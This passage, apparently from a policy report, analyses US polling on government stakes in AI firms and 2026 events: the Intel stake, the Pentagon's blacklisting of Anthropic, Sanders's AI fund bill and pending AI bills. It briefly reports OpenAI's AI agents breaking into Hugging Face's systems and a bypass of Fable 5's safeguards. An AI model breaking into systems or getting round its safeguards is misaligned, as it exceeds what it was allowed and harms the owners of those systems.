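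| Cygnal, September 2025 | Stakes in companies that receive government funding | 27% | 15% | 32% |
| Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | The Intel stake | 43% | 19% | 53% |
| Cygnal, September 2025 | The Intel stake, after a description of its purpose | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| PUP, August 2025 | Stakes in security-related companies that receive taxpayer support | 62% | Apparently not offered | 62% |
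| Verasight, June 2026 | Half the stock of AI companies, no sponsor named | 69% | Not offered | 69% |

Support was similar on the three general questions, between 28% and 32%, although three different firms asked them over 11 months. More than half of respondents were in favour whenever the question named a company or industry, or gave a reason. This suggests that many Americans object to state ownership in general but will accept it in particular cases.

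Before asking about the government's stake in Intel, Cygnal told respondents that it was meant to stabilize the company, expand American chipmaking and make sure the country did not depend on "foreign adversaries". Net support, the share in favour minus the share against, rose from −31 to +12 points. According to Cygnal's *Optimism Drops, While Trump & GOP Maintain Issue Trust with Midterm Voters* (2025), it rose by 40 points among Democrats and 50 among swing voters. The firm attributed the change to national security and concluded that the message "invest to beat China" could overcome ideological resistance.

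That conclusion is too strong. The text did not mention China, and it changed several other things. It gave the price as $8.9 billion and said most of the money came from grants already awarded under President Biden's chip programme, which may have reassured Democrats and people worried about the cost. It gave no argument against the deal. The same people answered both questions in order, so no comparison group heard about Intel without the security argument. Support rose by 21 points in Cygnal's poll and by 20 in Napolitan's. If Napolitan's Intel question contained no security argument, asking about a real company may explain most of the increase.

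A change of this size also suggests that opinions about government stakes are not very firm. In the same survey, Cygnal asked about Trump's takeover of the police in Washington, DC, which voters opposed by 50% to 46%. After hearing that the city had gone 12 days without a murder, they supported continued federal oversight by 50% to 46%. Net support rose by 8 points, compared with 43 for the Intel stake. Most voters already had a settled view of Trump's approach to crime, but few had thought much about whether the government should own shares. A short argument against government ownership might change their minds again.

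### Did Sanders's name reduce support?

Verasight's two versions of the stock-transfer question formed a split-sample experiment, so they provide better evidence about the effect of wording than comparisons between polls. The versions differed only in whether they named Sanders or said that "a Senator" had proposed the transfer. Support was 64% among the 841 people who saw his name and 69% among the 849 who did not.

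Verasight's margin of error of ±2.8 points applies to one percentage from the whole sample of 1,690. The margin is much larger for the difference between two percentages that each come from half the sample, so a 5-point difference is less certain than it may look. This larger margin can be worked out in four steps.

1. A simple random sample of 1,690 people would have a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,690), which is 2.38 points.
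2. Verasight's margin was larger because the firm weighted some answers more heavily to make the sample resemble the population, which makes the results less precise. Pollsters call the resulting increase in variance the design effect. Here it was (2.8 ÷ 2.38)², or about 1.4.
3. Without weighting, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 841 + 0.69 × 0.31 ÷ 849), or 2.29 points. Multiplying by the square root of 1.4 raises it to about 2.7 points.
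4. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result. That gives 5 ± 5.3 points, or roughly 0 to 10.

Sanders's name may therefore have made almost no difference, or it may have lowered support for the proposal by as much as 10 points. If it had no effect, chance would still produce a gap of at least this size about 6% of the time. These figures are approximate because Verasight rounded its percentages and weighting may have affected the two halves differently.

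Naming Sanders may also have made people's opinions stronger. The share who "somewhat" supported the transfer fell from 48% to 40%, while strong support rose from 21% to 24% and strong opposition from 12% to 15%. Both increases are small enough to be chance. The 8-point fall is less likely to be chance, but it is only one of several differences one could pick out after seeing the results.

The effect appears to have been larger among Republicans, whose support was 59% without Sanders's name and 48% with it. If about 340 Republicans answered each version, the 95% interval for this 11-point difference would be roughly 2 to 20 points. The party figures deserve some caution because support without Sanders's name was 82% among Democrats and 77% among independents, so about half of all respondents would have to be Republicans for the three groups to average 69%. Verasight may have omitted people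 in none of these groups from its breakdown.

Results for small groups can easily mislead. Among people aged 18 to 29, support was 81% without Sanders's name and 69% with it, a larger drop than among Republicans. Sanders has long been popular with young voters, so the drop is probably at least partly due to chance.

### Party cues and missing counterarguments

Sanders's name is a party cue, meaning information about which politicians support a policy. In some experiments such cues have had very large effects. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed liberal and conservative students either a generous or a strict welfare proposal. When the students learned which party backed the proposal, their views depended almost entirely on the party rather than the proposal's content. They mostly denied that their party had influenced them.

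Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope's *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019) bears more directly on how voters would react to a president's AI project. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so Barber and Pope could truthfully tell some people he supported the liberal position and others he supported the conservative one. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were especially likely to follow him in either direction. Neither experiment concerned state ownership, but there is no obvious reason why people would ignore party cues on a subject most of them know less about than welfare or taxes.

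The Intel polls fit these results. In PUP's survey, 83% of Republicans supported government stakes, although Republican leaders had opposed such measures for decades. In Cygnal's survey, Republicans favoured stakes in general by 44% to 36%, while 78% of Democrats opposed them. Yet 82% of Democrats supported the stock transfer when Verasight described it as a senator's proposal. Democrats may have preferred a public fund to a federal stake, but many probably didn't want Trump's administration to own companies.

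Democrats have also become warier of government in other ways. Fox News' *Socialism gaining ground among voters* reported in March 2026 that 48% of Democrats wanted the government to leave them alone rather than lend them a hand, up from 18% in August 2021, when Biden was president. A president of either party who proposed consolidating AI should therefore expect to win over some of their own party's voters and lose some of the other party's. Total support might change very little, even if the two parties switched positions.

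Verasight's question also contained no arguments for or against the transfer. In a real campaign, AI companies would make many arguments against it. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied how competing arguments affected support for a proposal to limit urban growth. An argument about preserving open space increased support when people heard it alone, but an equally strong argument about economic costs roughly cancelled it out. One-sided questions can therefore exaggerate how much support a proposal would keep in a campaign.

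Cost is the most obvious argument missing from the AI question. Verasight did not tell respondents that courts might require the government to pay for the stock, and its question did not include the word "tax", which Fortune (2026) used to describe Sanders's proposal. Half of Anthropic alone would cost about $1.1 trillion at its share price on 4 December. Some supporters would surely change their minds if taxpayers had to pay, although others might answer that the owners deserve less.

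### What voters hear in the word "socialism"

Opponents of public ownership often call it socialism, as some conservatives did with the Intel stake. In August 2026, CBS News asked 2,287 adults to explain the term in their own words. The most common answers were about government control or ownership, while others mentioned equality, fairness and helping people. Republicans and independents mentioned government control more often, while Democrats tended to mention equality, fairness and public services.

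A critic who called a single national AI project socialist would therefore be using the word roughly as most people understand it. The criticism would probably be most effective with Republicans, who are more likely to associate socialism with control and to dislike it. In the Fox News poll, 61% of voters said it would be bad for the country to move towards socialism and 38% said it would be good. But 55% of Democrats said it would be good, so the label might even increase support for the project among some of them.

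People sometimes support a policy even though they dislike the label others give it. A Cook Political Report poll of swing districts found that 62% had a favourable view of Medicare for All, a proposal for government health insurance for everyone, and 58% had a negative view of socialism, so at least 20% must have held both views. CBS News found a similar pattern among Republicans, who strongly favoured capitalism, although a slight majority would accept government price controls.

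People who like the word "socialism" don't necessarily want the state to own AI companies. Cygnal's *How Socialism & Negative Emotions Are Driving the Election and Trump Defection* (2026) reported that most voters who accepted the socialist label could not define it correctly. Cygnal's chief executive, Brent Buchanan, described socialism's appeal as a mood of protest against the economy and thought these voters had healthcare, housing and corporate power in mind. His clients have an interest in that interpretation, but it is consistent with what Democrats told CBS News.

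None of these polls tested how the label "socialist" affects support for a particular proposal. A pollster could test this by describing the same AI project to all respondents and telling a random half that critics call it socialist.

### A share of the profits is not state operation

A government can own a large part of a company without running it. Alaska's state investment fund, for example, holds shares in many companies and has helped pay residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Residents can like the dividend without wanting the state to run those companies. Similarly, someone who wants a share of OpenAI's profits may be happy for OpenAI's staff to keep building the models.

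The stock transfer would also leave several developers in business. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could still compete for customers if the same public fund owned half of each. Verasight's question did not mention merging them or barring any of them from frontier work. The fund might push the companies to cooperate, since it would gain little when one took business from another, but respondents are very unlikely to have meant to endorse that.

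In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders presented the issue as who will "own and control" the future, and the bill would give the public fund votes and board seats as well as dividends. Some of Verasight's respondents may have wanted such control too, but the question did not mention votes or board seats, so the 69% shows only support for the transfer as Verasight described it.

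A September 2026 poll by the Center for Strategic Politics came closer to asking about state operation. The writer Chance Phillips commissioned the poll, which surveyed 683 Democratic voters. *What Are Democrats Thinking?* (Phillips, 2026) announced that Democratic voters wanted to "nationalize artificial intelligence". A later article, *Popularist Public Ownership* (Phillips, 2026), reported that far more Democrats supported "public ownership and operation" of AI than opposed it. A supermajority supported it for healthcare and the electrical grid, and a slight majority supported it for railways.

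Phillips claimed a majority for the railways but only a lead for AI, which suggests that support for public AI fell short of half and that many Democrats were unsure. The lead is still notable because public operation goes well beyond owning stock. But the poll left out Republicans and independents, and it covered the next Democratic presidential primary, so many respondents may have imagined a government run by their own party. "Public operation" of AI could also mean a state developer that competes with private ones, as public universities do, and someone could support that while opposing a monopoly.

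Running an AI company also requires the public to trust the government's skill at building models, which matters less if the government only owns shares and mainly needs the company to make money. When RAND asked Americans whom they would most trust to operate advanced AI, at most a quarter chose the US government, so many people who want a public share of the profits probably want someone else to run the companies.

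Even financial success may not make federal ownership popular. By July 2026, the government's $8.9 billion stake in Intel had grown to $42 billion, according to Wilkins, but only 19% of voters in CNBC's poll that month called federal ownership appropriate. Many of them may not have known about the gain, but Napolitan's results suggest a different reason. Voters wanted the government to sell its Intel stock as quickly as possible, by 43% to 32%, so at least a quarter of those who favoured the purchase did not object to a quick sale. Those supporters could accept the government as a temporary investor, but a single national AI project would need it to stay in charge for years.

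## Reactions to government moves on AI companies

Between August 2025 and December 2026, the US government tried several kinds of control over AI companies and their suppliers, and politicians proposed others. The responses are in some ways better evidence about backlash than polls, because suing the Pentagon or resigning from OpenAI requires more sacrifice than answering a survey. But nobody in government tried to merge the frontier developers or bar any of them from competing, so reactions to full consolidation remain untested.

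| Episode | Step on the ladder | Instrument | In favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, August 2025 | Minority equity stake | Stock in return for federal grants | Trump, Intel, Bernie Sanders | Some free-market Republicans | Government became a large shareholder |
| Threat to Anthropic, February 2026 | Compelled contract | Defense Production Act | Pentagon | Anthropic | Threat not carried out |
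| Blacklisting of Anthropic, from February 2026 | Pressure to accept contract terms | Supply-chain-risk labels | Trump, Pentagon | Anthropic, many staff at rival companies | Courts split |
| Model releases, mid-2026 | Soft nationalization | Voluntary early access, one temporary restriction | Trump administration | Anthropic, over the restriction | More informal government influence |
| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | Half the stock, with votes | Tax payable in shares | Progressives | David Sacks | Not passed |
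| Donated stakes, June 2026 | Minority equity stake | Gifts of stock | Trump, Vance, Sam Altman | David Sacks | Proposal only |

### The Intel deal

On 7 August 2025 President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. They met four days later. On 22 August Intel agreed to give the government a 10% stake, mostly in return for grants the company was already due to receive. The government took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

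Senator Bernie Sanders supported the deal that made the government a large shareholder in Intel, having argued in 2022 that chipmakers should give taxpayers something in return for subsidies. Senator Rand Paul, a libertarian-leaning Republican, called it a step towards socialism, but few of his colleagues tried to stop it. Intel warned investors that the government's stake might hurt its business abroad, which brought in about three-quarters of its revenue.

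The government's stake in Intel took little from anyone who could easily have opposed it. Existing shareholders now owned a smaller part of the company, but it badly needed the money. Chief executive Lip-Bu Tan kept his job, and Congress had already approved the grants, so Trump did not need a vote. It is hard to know how willingly Intel agreed, since Trump had just demanded Tan's resignation.

The administration repeated the approach elsewhere. By June 2026 it held stakes in roughly 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Some were "golden" shares, which carry special rights. Dealing with companies separately probably helped, because it gave no industry a reason to resist as a group.

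### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model the military used for its most sensitive work, including the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement.

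Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until that Friday evening to agree. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) described two threats. Hegseth could declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would require defence contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in their military work, or he could invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards.

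Using the Act this way would have gone well beyond giving the government priority access to an existing product. A defence consultant told Axios that Anthropic could argue in court that the Act did not cover custom-built software for sensitive government work.

Two days later, Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called the threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. They were not quite as contradictory as he suggested, since an official could think the military needed Claude now and still worry about depending on a supplier that might refuse a later request. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor and offered to help with the move.

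Hegseth chose the label, and the administration cancelled Anthropic's government contracts. This was much easier than forcing Anthropic to remove Claude's safeguards, because the Pentagon would have needed the company's engineers to cooperate.

Anthropic could bear the direct loss. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, while its annualized revenue reached nearly $47 billion by May. Amodei also argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the label covered only customers' use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. The political damage was harder to contain, and 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

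According to The Cairo Review, reports in early June suggested that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was still using Anthropic's most capable model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. By early October, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits in March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked most of the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government again in August. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she found officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing them and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*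 (2026) reports that government lawyers had argued AI models were too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect like physical equipment.

A federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation, and upheld it 2 to 1 on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but said that a supplier's actions, not its motives, matter under the law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Claude's built-in restrictions might prevent it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that honestly enforcing restrictions the customer knew about was not the kind of risk Congress had meant.

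Trump nominated both judges in the majority, but another Republican, George H. W. Bush, nominated Henderson. Conservatives who are traditionally suspicious of executive power may therefore be unreliable allies for a president who wants more control over AI.

The Washington ruling left one designation in force, so defence contractors still have to keep Claude out of the work it covers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* noted that the court's broad reading might let agencies act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reported that in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, warning that companies could now be punished for refusing Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.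 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to reconsider, based on its record since 2018.

Neither ruling settles whether the government could take over or direct an AI company. Refusing to buy from a supplier is a much weaker power than running one, and no court has considered whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to remove safeguards. A president who tried to consolidate the industry by order would still face the limits on presidential power set in *Youngstown*. But the government can punish an uncooperative company by blacklisting it, without having to pay compensation.

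### Rival companies took the work

Hours after the talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, seemingly on terms that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon eventually accepted wording that allowed any lawful use.

The companies might have had a strong position if they had refused together, since the military wanted their models urgently. But they were competitors, so each could gain a customer when another refused, although Olson's theory might predict cooperation in such a small group. Competition would probably also weaken any joint resistance to consolidation, especially if the government let one company lead the national project.

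Many of the companies' employees took Anthropic's side. Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their employers to refuse the same two uses. More than 30, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in a court brief, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

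The protests were less effective at Google. Nearly 600 employees signed a protest letter when news of the company's likely Pentagon deal leaked, and the number of signatories later reached about a thousand. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff it was proud to work with the military.

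In 2018, by contrast, a revolt by Google employees had ended the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives several reasons for the change. Layoffs had made staff more cautious, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organize. In 2026 Google could also point out that its main competitors had already accepted similar terms.

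A thousand signatures is not many at a company whose parent has well over 180,000 employees. But only a small fraction of those employees can build frontier models, so losing a few dozen of the best would matter out of proportion to their number. Few of the protesters seem to have quit.

Their complaint was also fairly narrow, since the letters objected to surveillance and autonomous weapons but did not say the government should stay out of AI. Like the atomic scientists of 1945, some of these researchers might accept a state project with civilian leadership and firm limits on its use.

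### Early access to new models

The government also gained more say over model releases that year. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. He had backed out of signing an earlier, reportedly stronger order. The order he signed made the review voluntary and rejected licensing, but The Cairo Review reported that several AI executives now thought officials expected early access and continuous consultation.

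The government then temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted them, even though Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify such a broad restriction.

This is the soft nationalization that Cheng and Katzke predicted, although it came about more through improvised decisions than through legislation. It may also give the public little to react to. Someone who temporarily could not use Fable 5 would have noticed a missing product, but not necessarily a change in who controlled AI.

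### Talk of nationalization reaches the companies

By the spring of 2026, some people in the industry had begun to take full nationalization seriously. The Atlantic reported that AI companies were considering that they might cease to exist, and treated Hegseth's threat as an example of the powers a government could use. According to the website Claw Times, the magazine's reporting drew on a dozen conversations with former officials, policy experts and legal scholars, and covered options from a complete takeover to regulating the companies like utilities. Those conversations are good evidence that informed people were discussing nationalization, but much weaker evidence that the administration planned it.

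In early June, Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said that supporters of nationalizing frontier AI developers had the momentum, and that he had been warning other business leaders about it for six months. He blamed companies for boasting that AI had let them fire much of their workforce when the real reason for the layoffs might be a stronger competitor. He said an executive who did that might as well sign up for Sanders's manifesto.

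Karp has an interest in this argument. Palantir sells software to the government and uses other companies' models, so his customers would be happier if AI companies caused less trouble. He was also advising executives on how to avoid nationalization, and such advice is more persuasive if the danger sounds close.

### Sanders wants half, Altman offers a little

Sanders announced his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act at the start of June and released the text on 18 June. The one-time 50% tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026). That threshold would also cover many lesser-known companies, including suppliers of data centres and computing equipment. PYMNTS explained in *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) that a company with other businesses would have to split off its AI work so that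 the public received a stake only in that part. For Google, the split could be more disruptive than losing the stock.

An independent seven-member commission would manage the fund and hold its voting shares, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). Sanders wanted the public to have as many seats on each board as the other owners. With half the votes, the commission could block decisions but would normally need some private support to pass them. The bill therefore goes far beyond the Intel stake without putting the government in sole charge of any company.

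Sanders estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, or about $20,000 for every American. If it paid out 5% a year, each person would receive roughly $1,000. Schena (2026) reports in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that Alaska's oil fund set a slightly larger payment, $1,200 per resident, for 2026. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion that year, so its shares would not pay dividends soon. The fund would have to depend on more profitable companies or sell some of its stock.

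On the morning of 5 June, David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, attacked nationalization, warning that America might beat China in the AI race but end up with a Chinese-style social credit system. Hours later, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, so that the public would become "a partner". Vice President JD Vance also indicated that month that the White House would support owning AI stock.

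Trump's version was far milder than Sanders's. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies would donate a small part of their stock, which industry sources put at 1–5%. OpenAI's investors then valued it at more than $850 billion, so its donation would have been worth about $8.5 billion to $43 billion, compared with about $425 billion under Sanders's tax.

Altman had been suggesting a government stake to officials since early 2025, and he also spoke to Sanders directly. OpenAI published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. The company had an apparent incentive to offer 5% when others were asking for half, since a gift before it listed its shares would cost relatively little and might earn it goodwill. Anthropic, which had not discussed giving the administration any stock, was reportedly caught off guard by Trump's remarks.

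Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that even if the shares were a gift, the administration would probably have to either ask Congress for authority to hold them or pass them to a body affiliated with the government. Neither plan specified who would sit on the fund's board.

### Objections from people who want public AI

Some critics of Bernie Sanders's bill share his worries about private power. In June the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that owning AI stock would give the government a reason to protect AI companies. If the fund profited from Nvidia's chip sales, its managers would want Nvidia to sell more chips. They pointed to Norway, whose state fund owns large stakes in oil companies but does not seem to have made them greener (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*).

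They preferred to tax data centres' energy use and to create a public option, meaning AI models that public institutions would build and run alongside private ones. Their example was Apertus, a Swiss model that public researchers trained on a public supercomputer. They admitted that it could not match OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. A public option avoids most of the opposition that a takeover would provoke, because no company has to close, but it may struggle to attract users while better private models remain available.

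In August, the same two writers called for nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if investors rejected the companies. This was less of a reversal than it sounds, because they still wanted publicly run AI. In October, Spencer Ackerman called for confiscating the companies whether or not investors rejected them.

All three writers wanted public institutions to operate AI, which would not happen under Senator Sanders's bill, but none proposed closing every private competitor. So even on the left, the best-known plans for public ownership were not for a single national project.

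### The companies ask for a slowdown

On 12 September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. Governments had rarely heard such a request from the heads of the main developers. Altman also delayed OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027. Alarm had been growing since July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

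On 14 September, Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also claimed that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. This claim matters for consolidation because Trump objected mainly to slowing down and to rules that would bind him, and he had shown little reluctance to use government power against a company he disliked.

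Sacks objected on different grounds. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* reports that he told the companies they were free to slow down on their own, and accused them of wanting an antitrust exemption so that they could form a cartel. He had a point about competition, because a government-approved agreement among the leading developers to limit their pace could end much of the rivalry between them without nationalizing them.

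The dispute led to a modest accord, which Trump signed later in September with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that the accord was voluntary and relied largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Advocates of regulation thought it left too much to the companies.

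According to the *Washington Examiner*, Trump announced a task force on 4 October called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A task force can only advise or coordinate unless its members use their agencies' existing powers, so this one is more limited than the state AI project its name might suggest. Two months later, private companies were still building all the leading American models. Clayton's role could make closer links between developers and the intelligence agencies more likely, which would fit the gradual path that *The Cairo Review* described.

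### The midterms and the bills for 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. AI came up in campaigns across the country, mostly in arguments about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly. The result is therefore weak evidence that voters want AI regulation and almost no evidence on whether they want public ownership.

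The main bills before Congress in 2026 would mostly regulate private developers. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins. The table draws mainly on WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

| Bill or draft | Sponsors | Main measure | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Audits, and power to suspend development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Regulates |
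| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Developers must be able to shut their systems down | Regulates |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | Regulates |
| Revised Senate safety bill | Thune and Cruz (Republicans), Klobuchar (Democrat) | Reportedly makes companies legally responsible for reducing harms | Regulates |
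| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Prohibits |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Sanders (independent) | Public fund takes half the stock | Owns |

None of these bills would have the government operate a frontier developer. The Frontier Act comes closest to direct control, since the commerce secretary could halt a company's work, but the company would keep its owners and managers. A draft by Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn did mention "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review treated this as contingency planning, not a policy she expected to carry out soon.

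Regulation has better prospects than ownership, partly because members of both parties have backed specific bills. But Trump could veto them, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. AP reports that legislators also disagree about whether federal rules should replace state ones. In Tsebelis's terms, the midterms moved both houses closer to regulation, but the president, whose agreement they will usually need, remains unwilling.

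### Where the coalitions break

Politicians from both parties can agree that the public should share in the wealth from AI. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, wanted the government to force AI companies to hand over half their equity, the same share Sanders proposed. Trump and Altman also liked the general idea. But the agreement weakens over whether companies may refuse, how much they must give, and who votes the shares. Altman could support companies voluntarily giving a small stake with few powers attached and still strongly oppose Sanders's bill.

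The two sides also want public control for different purposes. Aschenbrenner and the US-China Commission imagined a national effort to reach AGI before China. Trump wants to win the same race, though so far through private companies. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and said in December that AI development should count as a national emergency. He might support public ownership because it could slow the companies down, and someone worried about China might oppose it for the same reason. The government would have to state the purpose of a single national project, and would probably lose one group's support by doing so.

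AI safety brings together a different group of politicians, from both parties. Sanders has worked with Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, and Senator John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, has worked with Democrats. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would get ahead. People who agree on audits could still easily disagree about a government monopoly on AI development.

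Opposition to any frontier AI development is also growing. In December, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt such development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. Supporters of a national project could mistake anger at AI companies for support for their plan, when some of the angriest people would also oppose a government laboratory building the same systems.

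Statements by politicians and executives cannot show how many voters would join any of these coalitions. Bannon and Sanders both have large followings, but their followers have not had to decide whether to accept public ownership from a president they dislike. The experiments on party cues suggest that many would change their minds. Trump's offer of a "partnership" also did not require anyone to give up a favourite chatbot, pay compensation or risk their retirement savings, and opponents would raise all three in a real campaign.

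The actions of 2026 that took more effort or risk are also limited as evidence of public opinion. The employees who wrote letters were an unusual group of workers, and the number of people who left ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal leaves out those who disapproved but kept using it. A state ballot measure on owning AI stock, with paid campaigns on both sides, would be a much better test of what voters would do. It would still provide little evidence about support for a single national project unless it also proposed shutting down the competing companies.
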